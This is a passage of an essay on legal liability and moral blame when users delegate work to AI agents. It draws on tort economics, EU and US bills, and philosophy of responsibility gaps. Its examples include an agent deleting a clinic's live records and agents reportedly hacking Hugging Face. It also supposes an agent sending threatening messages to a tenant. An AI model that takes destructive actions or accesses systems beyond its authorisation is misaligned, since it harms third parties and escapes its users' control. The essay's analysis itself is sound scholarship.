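The same is true of the dental software firm. In the earlier example, its better agent carried an expected loss of $10 a job, so the firm could reasonably skip a $50 backup. Suppose each job saves the firm $8. Over a thousand jobs, the firm would gain $8,000 and expose its customers to expected losses of $10,000, yet no court applying the formula to the backup would call the firm negligent. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to pay $10 a job, so it would run only the jobs worth more than that.

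A simplified version of Shavell's model puts this in symbols. Let *b(z)* be the benefit of running *z* jobs, *x* the amount spent on care for each job, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss. The net benefit to everyone is

b(z) − z[x + p(x)L]

A user who takes reasonable care and is liable only for negligence receives b(z) − zx, so the user's calculation leaves out the expected harm to other people, zp(x)L.

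A court could in principle find that running the agent for the last few hundred jobs was itself negligent. Shavell argues that courts seldom do this because they would need to know how much each job was worth to the person who ran it. This problem is probably greater for agents than for lorries or cranes, since a user may start another job by typing just one more sentence.

None of this shows that the developer should pay. Users decide how many tasks to delegate, and developers influence that number through the price. A developer that had to pay for accidents would presumably add the expected cost to its price, and people would delegate less. But if it charged everyone 50 cents more per task, users who have the AI summarise emails would be paying for the risks created by users who have it delete databases. The increase would discourage safe tasks unless the developer could charge more for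 the dangerous ones.

### Strict liability for developers

The most ambitious proposals apply only to the worst harms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states that would impose strict liability on the developers of the most advanced models, treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. One reason it gives is that no victim, deployer or smaller supplier could absorb or insure a loss of that size. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers at a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes a proposal covering both developers and deployers, for deaths and serious physical injuries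 connected with an AI cyber incident. The difference matters to users because a business that uses an agent is a deployer.

The clinic would gain nothing from these proposals, because losing its appointments is neither a catastrophe nor a physical injury. These limits have a basis in American common law, which reserves this kind of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Training a model that could help bring down a power grid might qualify, but running an office agent that millions of people use almost certainly would not.

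Most claims against developers would therefore rely on product liability. Lawyers also call this strict, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. An agent that wrongly deletes data once in 20,000 jobs, and does better than human administrators, may not be defective. In many American states, a claimant who challenges a product's design has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk, so the court ends up applying something like the Hand formula. The Future of Life Institute adds that American courts are unsure whether AI models are products.

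The institute also complains that developers use contracts to pass their liability on to smaller businesses, which have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. This is a fair point about the model, since a small firm can't retrain an agent that mistakes silence for abandonment. But a small firm can still deny the agent permission to delete, so the complaint doesn't show that the dental software firm had no easy way to prevent the loss.

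### Strict or vicarious liability for whoever runs the agent

The case for making the user pay without fault relies on Shavell's point about how often people act. The firm decides how many jobs to run and keeps the savings, so it should also pay for the accidents that result. The clinic also knows who the firm is, but may never discover which company trained the model. Krook's proposal to make users strictly liable for well-known risks is a version of this rule.

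Vicarious liability already makes employers pay for wrongs that careful supervision failed to prevent, but it may not achieve the same result for AI agents without new legislation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that a court must first find a wrong by the agent, and an agent that owes no duties cannot breach one.

The institute's solution is to give AI agents their own legal duties. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in a law review article from the same circle of scholars, likewise argue that agents should have to obey the law without acquiring rights. If an agent breached a duty, the user or developer would be liable for that breach, and the agent itself would not pay damages.

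A court could instead pretend that a person had done what the agent did and ask whether that person would have been liable. In the deletion case, a competent human administrator who destroyed a paying customer's only records after two quiet weeks would clearly have been negligent, so the firm would pay even if the office manager had been careful. The institute calls this test the "Fictive Approach" and objects that it may hide important differences between people and AI systems. The objection is a good one where an agent makes fewer but stranger mistakes than people do, because a court would hold each strange mistake against the agent without crediting it for the ordinary mistakes it avoided.

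Some wrongs, such as fraud, require intention as well as bad conduct. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They think this would serve the same practical function as legal personhood without making the AI a legal person.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, recommend objective standards, under which courts judge conduct without asking what anyone intended. Copyright, freedom of speech and criminal law often make liability depend on intention, and current AI agents don't have intentions in the way that people do. If courts required proof of intention, people could escape liability by using AI. Under an objective standard, a court might presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions,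 require reasonable care, or impose strict liability.

On this account, the people who design, deploy and use the program are responsible, and nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. This directly counters the argument that delegation lowers the user's duty. It helps less in choosing between user and developer, because an objective standard can apply to either. It would also change little for the clinic, whose negligence claim never depended on intention. The theory is more useful where a statute requires intention, as the main American hacking law does.

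Suppose a legislature made users pay for any harm their agents cause, regardless of fault. A firm that had tested its agent and restricted its access would owe as much after an accident as one that had done neither. The rule would raise the firm's liability without raising its duty of care. It would still encourage precautions, because firms with fewer accidents would pay less.

That encouragement is weak if the user can't afford the damages, a problem Shavell analysed in 1986. In the earlier example, an agent with access to every customer's data had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, so a backup at $50 a job was well worth buying. If the firm has only $300,000, it can't lose more than that, and its own expected loss is $300,000 ÷ 20,000 = $15. It would save money by skipping the backup, even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if insurers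 charged more to firms without backups. A developer is more likely to have the money, which is a practical reason to make it liable regardless of who could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

### Where European law puts the user

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, is the broadest no-fault law for AI products and covers those placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. A business that only uses an agent is not liable under the Directive, but it can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product and then supplies it or puts it into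 service.

The clinic could not use these rules, because only human beings can claim and the Directive covers lost data only if nobody used them for professional purposes. The sister whose photographs were deleted from the shared family album could claim her financial loss from the developer, perhaps the cost of recovering the files, if a defect in the agent caused the deletion. Her brother's carelessness in running the agent would not reduce what the developer owes her, though national law might let the developer recover part of the money from him. In England, by contrast, the UK Taskforce expects careless users to be more exposed to liability than the makers of general-purpose models.

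In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. The presumption could have applied to a business that ignored the instructions for a high-risk system. It would have applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. A European clinic suing a careless user must therefore rely on national law, with no special help in proving causation.

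The Munich ruling against Google leaves a delegator's duty open, because the users who Google argued could have checked its AI summaries had asked a question, not sent an agent to act. The case does illustrate the arithmetic of the $1 check. The publishers would have been safe only if nearly every reader had checked, whereas Google could correct the summary once. The court did not base its decision on that economic argument.

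### Where American law and the pending bills put the user

California's AB 316 bars both users and developers from blaming the AI's autonomy. Under the statute's text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, and the claimant still has to establish a case. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, therefore overstates the statute's effect by describing it as assigning liability to the business that deployed the agent.

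A California court would therefore reject the dental software firm's defense if it rested on the agent's having chosen the deletion itself and nothing else. The firm could still argue that nobody would have expected the agent to delete data, or that the developer should have included a confirmation step. AB 316 removes one defense but does not change the existing rule, set out in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

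Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would move much more of the burden to developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Barnes & Thornburg add that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. A deployer that gave an agent a careless instruction and a powerful login would probably escape a claim under the bill, because it would have neither modified the system nor intentionally misused it.

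The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would apply different tests to users and developers. It responds to a weakness in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Johnson explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Ohm told the Senate hearing that reports of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, fears that existing law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

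As Mills summarises it, the bill would make developers liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do. It would make "AI agent operators" liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The test for developers resembles negligence, while the test for operators requires some actual knowledge.

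Mills does not define "operator", so a laboratory testing its own model might be both operator and developer. It is unclear whether the operator must know only that the agent is running or also that it is likely to hack. The wording also attaches recklessness to the agent, although recklessness normally means that someone saw a risk and took it anyway. Roll Call describes the plan more simply, as liability for "users" who deploy an agent recklessly. On that reading, an ordinary user who never thought about hacking would not be liable, but one who saw the agent probing another company's network and let it continue would be.

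Knowledge may become easier to prove. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, thinks only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could plausibly say it hadn't known they might. That reasoning is persuasive for companies that test models with strong hacking skills, but weaker for an office manager who wants lower costs. The manager's agent also used a login that the firm had given it, so the deletion was probably not hacking, and the bill would not change the clinic's claim.

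Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would create the broadest developer liability of the three federal proposals. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The clinic is one such third party. Neither account describes a new duty for users, so a claim against the firm would presumably still depend on state negligence law and the firm's contract. If the clinic could collect from the developer without proving fault, it would have less reason to sue the firm.

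California is testing how far existing law reaches. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's agents on 30 September 2026, according to Mills, and sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times (November 2026), in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", reports the state's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state is arguing fault, even though its target is a developer. OpenAI both built the agents and set them to work, whereas a small business that buys an agent does only the second. A judgment against OpenAI might not show which of these roles made it responsible.

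### Whether users would stop being careful

The main economic objection to full developer liability is that it would make users careless. If the developer always paid for deleted records, the office manager would have no financial reason to spend $5 phoning the clinic, even though the call would prevent an expected loss of $45. The developer would have to build such losses into its price, so careful users would subsidise careless ones. It might also remove the AI's power to delete records, a change that cost more than it saved in the earlier example.

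The objection is strongest for harm to strangers. Users already have reasons to protect their own files, keep their customers and honour their contracts. The dental software firm would probably lose the clinic's business whoever paid the damages. Users have fewer reasons to stop an agent from damaging the records of someone they will never deal with.

Liability can be shared, but splitting every loss equally between user and developer, regardless of fault, would weaken both sides' incentive to take care. Each would bear the full cost of its own precautions and receive only half the benefit. The user's share of the $45 would be $22.50, still enough to make the phone call worthwhile. But if the only effective precaution cost $30, the user would skip it, even though it would prevent $45 of harm.

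A better rule would make the developer pay by default, but make the user pay if they had skipped a precaution worth taking. Skipping the $30 precaution would then expose the user to the whole $45. Shavell's work supports a similar rule, strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, for accidents that both the injurer and the victim could have prevented. With AI agents, the careless person may be a user who is neither the injurer nor the victim. The law would therefore need to let the developer compensate the clinic and then recover money from the firm, so that the clinic would still be paid if the firm was insolvent.

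Making the user repay everything would also give developers less reason to design for people who don't read warnings, because a developer that expected many users to be careless would save money each time one of them was. A court can take account of both the developer's and the user's failures by dividing the loss according to comparative fault, which AB316 allows defendants to argue. In the clinic's case, it might assign part of the loss to the developer, whose agent deleted databases without asking, and part to the firm, which kept no backup. To set the shares, the court would first have to decide what the office manager should have done.

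## Whether a user is culpable for harm they did not specifically foresee

Even after a court has decided what the office manager should have done, people can disagree about whether the manager deserves blame for not doing it. The manager meant no harm and never pictured a clinic closed for a two-week holiday. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) distinguishes between calling an act wrong and calling the person who did it blameworthy. A kleptomaniac who takes a candy bar plainly acts wrongly, but that doesn't settle whether she is to blame.

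Some philosophers think that when a machine makes its own choices and someone is harmed, there may be no one who meets the conditions for culpability. They call this a responsibility gap.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

The term comes from a 2004 paper, Matthias's *The responsibility gap*. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are culpable for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
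2. Nobody has enough knowledge of, or control over, a machine that changes its own rules as it works.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be culpable either.
4. So some of the harm that learning machines do is nobody's fault.

Matthias bases the requirement of knowledge and control on ordinary practice. An operator can learn from the operating manual what a machine will do, and so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

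Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory. It also could not have removed such errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Human supervision is often impossible too, since the machine may have more information than its operator or act too quickly.

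Matthias's example of a robot dog is closer to a private user's position. The dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a small child while running around the apartment. Matthias asks whether the parents are responsible because they switched it on, or nobody is.

Matthias says little to defend the premise that machines can't be culpable. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, gives the usual reason, that robots lack the necessary moral capacities. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

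The cloud agent could surprise the office manager without having learned anything on the job, because it chose steps that the manager never saw. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility gaps can also arise with systems that don't learn.

The weakest part of Matthias's argument is the claim that no human has enough control. The parents could not have predicted the gallop, but they could see that a heavy robot was running around near a small child, and they could have switched it off. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. In another footnote, he argues that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against error and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But a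 user who knows that an agent wrongly deletes data once in 500 jobs knows enough to decide whether to make a backup.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify the attack. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

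Sparrow thinks it would be unsatisfactory to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible. The more autonomous the machine, the less fair it is to blame the people who designed it or sent it into battle. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

That conclusion rests on the principles of just war, which don't govern cloud storage. But Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. Although the clinic's owners have lost much less, they could still reasonably want the same kind of answer.

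Danaher's 2016 paper is about punishment. He thinks strict liability or insurance funds could compensate the victims of robots. But people who suffer harm also want to find a wrongdoer who deserves to be punished, and he cites evidence that this desire is close to universal. As robots cause more harm, more people will look for a culprit, but neither the robot nor its makers will usually deserve punishment. Danaher calls this mismatch a "retribution gap". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add, citing him, that frustrated victims may look for a scapegoat.

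Danaher thinks retributive blame is appropriate for people who intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent, but not for people who were merely negligent. By that standard, an office manager who forgot about backups would not be a fitting target for blame, but one who knew that the agent sometimes deleted live data, and didn't care, would be. Retribution gaps may therefore be common where users are ordinarily careless and rarer where they are reckless.

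### Philosophers who deny the gap

Critics of the responsibility gap dispute different parts of the argument. Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that a self-driving car or a military robot acts in some sense, but argues that it acts together with the people who set its goals and supervise it, so they are responsible. On this account, the manager remains responsible because the agent was working on the manager's project with the manager's login. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose sharing responsibility among several parties when a medical AI is opaque.

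Nyholm's account works well for identifying who should answer the clinic's questions. It is less clear that being in charge makes someone culpable, since a person can be nominally in charge of a machine but have little chance of stopping it.

Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, responds to this problem by disputing what control requires. A commander can't choose which target an autonomous weapon will hit, but does choose whether to deploy it, and that choice can determine whether the harm happens. Likewise, the office manager didn't know the agent was considering that particular database and so could not have told the agent to spare it, but could have kept the agent away from customer data.

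Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017), in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, set a stricter test for a responsibility gap. It must seem fitting to hold somebody to account to a degree that none of the available people deserves. Harm without fault isn't enough, since many storms and falling trees cause that too. They think everyday ideas about responsibility can handle the supposed examples. This usefully corrects Matthias, because if everyone involved took every reasonable precaution, there may be no missing culprit.

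Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) relies on the many ways people hold one another responsible. Even if nobody deserves punishment, it may be appropriate to demand an explanation, criticise someone's attitude or insist that they put things right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to say exactly when it arises and why it would matter. He is not persuaded by warnings about bad consequences or by Sparrow's appeal to just war.

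Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that there may be gaps but think people can tolerate them. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though the builders took all reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards for bridges, while lawyers still disagree about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. That is fair, but some precautions against an agent's mistakes, such as keeping backups, were in use long before AI agents existed.

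### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability.** Nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain to one another why it happened or what part they played.
- **Public accountability.** Officials can't explain a decision to the public, perhaps because a private contractor's software made it.
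- **Active responsibility.** The people who design or use a system don't recognise their obligation to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to meet it.

If the dental software firm kept a detailed log, it could tell the clinic exactly which signs the agent had mistaken for disuse. That explanation would largely close the gap in moral accountability, but the clinic might still have nobody to blame. A firm could also be obviously culpable for having no backup and still be unable to explain what the agent did.

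The gap in active responsibility concerns what people do before an accident, so it bears most directly on the duty of care. If the office manager thinks that safety is the developer's job, and the developer thinks that users will keep backups, each may neglect a precaution that the other is counting on. Closing this gap also helps close the gap in culpability, because users who know what their agents can't do and what is expected of them have fewer excuses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that then kills civilians.

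*Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that much of the dispute about gaps repeats older arguments about responsibility, especially about the importance of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. The older argument that matters most for someone who gives an agent a vague goal is about whether people can be to blame for a risk they never thought of.

### Three office managers

Suppose three small firms use the same agent, and each firm's office manager types "cut our cloud bill". In each case, the agent deletes the live records of a clinic closed for a holiday.

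Ruth has read the developer's warning that the agent sometimes mistakes idle databases for abandoned ones. She knows that her firm has no separate backup. She thinks about paying for one, decides that an accident is unlikely, and starts the agent.

Colin has never read the warning, which was on a page he clicked past while installing the agent. He has not looked for any other information, and he doesn't think about backups or deletion.

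Joan has read the warning, paid for a separate backup and tested that she could restore a database from it. The night before the deletion, a faulty update at the backup company silently corrupts her copies, and the clinic's records are lost anyway.

None of the three foresaw the exact sequence of events. Joan's case is easy, because she knew about the risk and took a sensible precaution against it, so she is excused under almost any theory. Ruth's case also looks easy, but on one theory it is not. The hardest case is Colin, whose defence is that he didn't know.

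### Tracing ignorance back to a knowing fault

Ignorance often excuses people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of someone who presses what looks like a light switch but starts a treadmill, which throws another person to the floor. The person who pressed it seems blameless if they had no reason to suspect what the switch did. The entry adds that their ignorance may not excuse them if it was their own fault, perhaps because they ignored a sign above the switch.

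Holly Smith described the structure of such cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). Her main example is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. The doctor doesn't know about the danger, but would have learned of it by reading a recent medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant when they later do harm. Colin's benighting act was clicking past the warning.

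Smith's analysis identifies two acts to judge, skipping the warning and starting the agent, and philosophers disagree about how blame for one affects blame for the other. Most think that if Colin was to blame for skipping the warning, his ignorance doesn't fully excuse him for starting the agent. A minority think he could be to blame only for skipping the warning, which would put him in the same position as a user who skipped it and never ran the agent.

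Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen accept the usual opinion and draw a surprising conclusion from it. Applied to Colin, their argument runs as follows:

1. Colin did not know that starting the agent was wrong, so he is to blame for starting it only if he is to blame for not knowing.
2. People can't choose their beliefs directly, so he is to blame for not knowing only if he is to blame for an earlier act that kept him ignorant, such as clicking past the warning.
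3. He is to blame for clicking past it only if he knew at the time that he shouldn't, or if he was to blame for not knowing that.
4. If he didn't know, the search has to go back to a still earlier act, and so on.
5. The search can end only with an act that he did while consciously believing it to be wrong, all things considered.

Philosophers call such an act akratic. Rosen concludes that all blame begins with an akratic act, so Colin is blameless unless his ignorance resulted from something he did knowing it was wrong.

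Zimmerman and Neil Levy, another defender of the argument, think such moments are rare. Rosen puts more emphasis on how hard they are to detect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* quotes his contrast between an akratic person, who keeps believing that an act is wrong while doing it, and an ordinary weak-willed person, who loses confidence in that belief when the time comes to act. Many people probably think "I ought to read this" when a warning appears, then tell themselves it is only the usual legal text. By the time they click, they no longer believe they are doing anything wrong.

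Even Ruth could be blameless under this argument. She knew about the risk, but suppose she sincerely believed that saving the firm money justified taking it. Her mistake would then be moral rather than factual. Rosen applies the same rule to both kinds of ignorance, so he would blame her only if she was at fault for holding that belief. Most people would find this hard to accept, as do philosophers such as Matthew Talbert, who think blame depends on how much someone cares about other people's interests. If Ruth knew she was risking the clinic's records to save a few dollars, her choice showed too little concern for the clinic, even if she thought the risk was justified.

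### Whether knowing about the risk is enough

Many philosophers agree that blame requires some awareness but deny that it requires a conscious belief that one is doing wrong. One reason is that people could otherwise avoid blame by never thinking about whether what they do is right. A belief can also influence someone who isn't thinking about it. A pilot who skips part of the pre-flight checklist may not be picturing a crash, but would mention the danger at once if asked why the checklist exists.

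Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who knows they might be doing serious wrong can be blameworthy for going ahead. His main example is killing a creature without knowing whether it has significant moral status. Philip Robichaud requires even less for blame. A driver may believe that checking the brake lights before every trip would be good but isn't required. If the driver doesn't check, the lights fail and someone dies, Robichaud thinks the driver can be to blame. Levy objects that when people have some reason to check, but not a decisive one, chance differences in mood and circumstance determine whether they do, so it would be unfair to expect them to choose correctly.

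Levy's objection is more persuasive for brake lights, which seldom fail, than for Ruth's case, because a written warning about deleted databases is a strong reason to protect a customer's only records. Many users like Colin would also be culpable under Robichaud's approach, because anyone who has used software for a few years has probably thought that it would be good to read the warnings. A user who had never had that thought would not be culpable under this approach.

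Philosophers also disagree about how specific the awareness has to be. In earlier work, Zimmerman held that people are to blame only for consequences they specifically foresaw. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough if a consequence of the same general type was foreseeable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who doesn't prepare for class and then answers an important question wrongly. She need only have foreseen the risk of misleading her students, not the question itself.

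The teacher seems clearly at fault, so the broader view is more plausible. It is also closer to the legal test of foreseeability, and it raises the same problem of how broadly to describe the harm. Describing it as mistaken deletion of data again seems sensible, because that is specific enough for Ruth to know which precaution to take. Most writers also require the person to have foreseen, or been able to foresee, an increase in the risk, since a bare possibility gives nobody a reason to act differently.

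Daniel Miller (2017) raises a difficulty for applying the legal test directly to moral blame. A person can blamelessly fail to foresee something foreseeable, and if blameless ignorance excuses an act, it should also excuse the act's consequences. So it isn't enough to blame Colin for the deletion that he could have foreseen it. Anyone who blames him has to show that he was at fault for failing to foresee it.

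### Failing to use the capacities one has

In his 1961 essay *Negligence, Mens Rea, and Criminal Responsibility*, H.L.A. Hart imagined a workman who is mending a roof in a busy town and throws building material into the street without checking whether anyone is below. The workman may honestly say that he didn't think. Hart argued that people can control whether they think, and that "I didn't think" is often an admission of fault.

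Hart proposed two questions for judging whether someone is to blame for negligence. Did the person fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken? And could this person, with their own mental and physical capacities, have taken them? The legal standard of reasonable care depends largely on the first question. The second protects people who could not have done better, such as a confused elderly user who tried to read the warning but did not understand it. A court might find that user negligent, but Hart could still say they were not to blame.

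Joseph Raz reached a similar position in *Responsibility and the Negligence Standard* (2010). He thought people are responsible for failures within their "domain of secure competence", the range of things they can normally rely on themselves to do. A competent adult who drops a glass through inattention can't treat the accident as something that merely happened to them. For most office managers, this domain includes reading a one-page warning but not predicting how an AI will classify a silent database.

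In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher argues that people can be culpable for harm they did not foresee. In his best-known case, a mother named Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. She showed no ill will, and she had no earlier duty to set a reminder because the dispute was unpredictable. Sher still thinks she is to blame, because she should and could have remembered, and because her failure arose from the psychological features that make her the person she is.

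Critics have two main objections to this. Levy says nobody can decide to remember something, so expecting Alessandra to remember amounts to expecting her to be lucky. Angela Smith says a merely causal link between someone's psychology and a bad result does not justify blame. Both objections are strong in cases of pure forgetting, and Alessandra may well be blameless.

They are much weaker against Colin, who failed to look for information rather than forgetting something he had no means of bringing to mind. People can decide to look for information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes norms that require people to be aware of something from duties of inquiry, which require them to find out. The case for blaming Colin needs only a duty of inquiry, which can be as small as reading what the developer says about deletion before giving the agent permission to delete.

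FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, explains why such a failure can be culpable even if it didn't begin with the person knowingly doing wrong. He argues that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so because of a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity. Levy replies that people with these vices don't recognise them as vices, and so see no reason to change. That may be true of somebody brought up to dismiss all criticism, but Colin only had to stop at a page already on his screen.

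| | Zimmerman and Rosen | Awareness of risk is enough | Hart, Raz and Sher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who ignored the warning | To blame if she believed it was wrong overall, or was at fault for not believing it | To blame | To blame |
| Colin, who never looked | To blame only if his ignorance began with a knowing fault | To blame if he suspected that he ought to check | To blame if he could reasonably have been expected to look |
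| Joan, who took care | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |

The choice between these theories matters most for Colin, who is probably the most common kind of user. Zimmerman's later work suggests the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In 2017 he wrote that he meant his strict conditions only for the form of blameworthiness that might justify punishment. Robichaud (2025), in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, reviews the book in which Zimmerman returned to the subject. If blame comes in several forms, Colin may deserve criticism but not punishment, and may owe the clinic an apology and help rebuilding its records. This also fits Danaher's view that mere negligence should not be punished. It seems the right judgment of Colin, as long as the warning was easy to find and he could understand it. If the developer had buried it on the fortieth page of its terms, much of the blame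 would shift to the developer.

### Knowingly entering a gap

Suppose Matthias is right that nobody controls an agent closely enough to be culpable for its particular choices. Ruth knows this before she starts the agent, and she also knows that she won't be able to predict what it will do. Her decision to start it is still an ordinary human act, and she has full control over it and knows most of the relevant facts.

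This is the most serious difficulty for anyone who uses the gap as an excuse. The agent's unpredictability may excuse Ruth for the choice of database, but it was also one of her reasons to make a backup. If she starts the agent without one, we can trace blame for the lost records to that decision, just as Smith traces blame for the baby's blindness to the failure to read the journal.

But entering a gap is not always a fault. Matthias notes that a society may decide to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the dangers, and a user can make the same judgment about a particular job. In the earlier worked example, a backup cost more than it was worth for the better agent with narrow access, so a manager who ran that agent without one would have entered the gap knowingly and reasonably. Once the agent could reach every customer's data, the backup was worth buying,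 and the same manager would have been at fault for leaving it out. Sparrow's rule, under which nobody may use a machine that typically leaves no one responsible, would forbid using the agent for either job. That is too strict for office work, where losses are usually less serious than a death and a backup can often reverse them.

A user might also delegate to have an excuse. Imagine a landlord who wants to get rid of a difficult tenant, tells an agent to "sort out the flat" and takes care not to ask how. If the agent sends the tenant threatening messages, the landlord's ignorance was deliberate. Even Zimmerman and Rosen could blame the landlord, provided the landlord knew it was wrong to arrange things this way.

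Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for an autonomous machine in advance. The director of the dental software firm could similarly promise customers that the firm will take responsibility for whatever its agents do. The clinic would then know whom to approach, and the director would have a reason to insist on backups. But accepting responsibility for an accident doesn't make someone culpable for it. If Joan's director had made this promise, the firm would owe the clinic a remedy even though nobody at the firm had done anything wrong.

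### Two users and one accident

Suppose Alan, at a fourth firm, does exactly what Ruth did. He reads the warning, has no backup, decides an accident is unlikely and types the same instruction. His customer's clinic comes back from its holiday a day earlier, the agent detects that the clinic's database is in use, and nothing happens.

In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper called *Moral Luck* about how luck affects moral judgment. Nagel observed that people hold two conflicting beliefs. They think someone should be judged only for what is within their control, yet they blame a driver who neglects his brakes and kills a child far more than an equally careless driver who meets nobody on the road. Nagel thought neither belief was easy to give up.

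Zimmerman offers a way to keep most of both by distinguishing how much someone is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. Ruth is to blame for her decision and for the lost records, while Alan is to blame only for his decision. But they are equally blameworthy, since the date of a holiday does not reflect on either of them.

If 500 managers who have read the same warning each run the early agent once without a backup, one of them on average will destroy a customer's records. The other 499 will save some money and probably conclude that they were sensible. If luck makes no difference to the degree of blame, anyone who thinks Ruth behaved badly should think just as badly of all of them. That is uncomfortable but seems correct. It also means that a firm that reprimands people only after an accident will, on these figures, miss nearly all of those who took the same risk.

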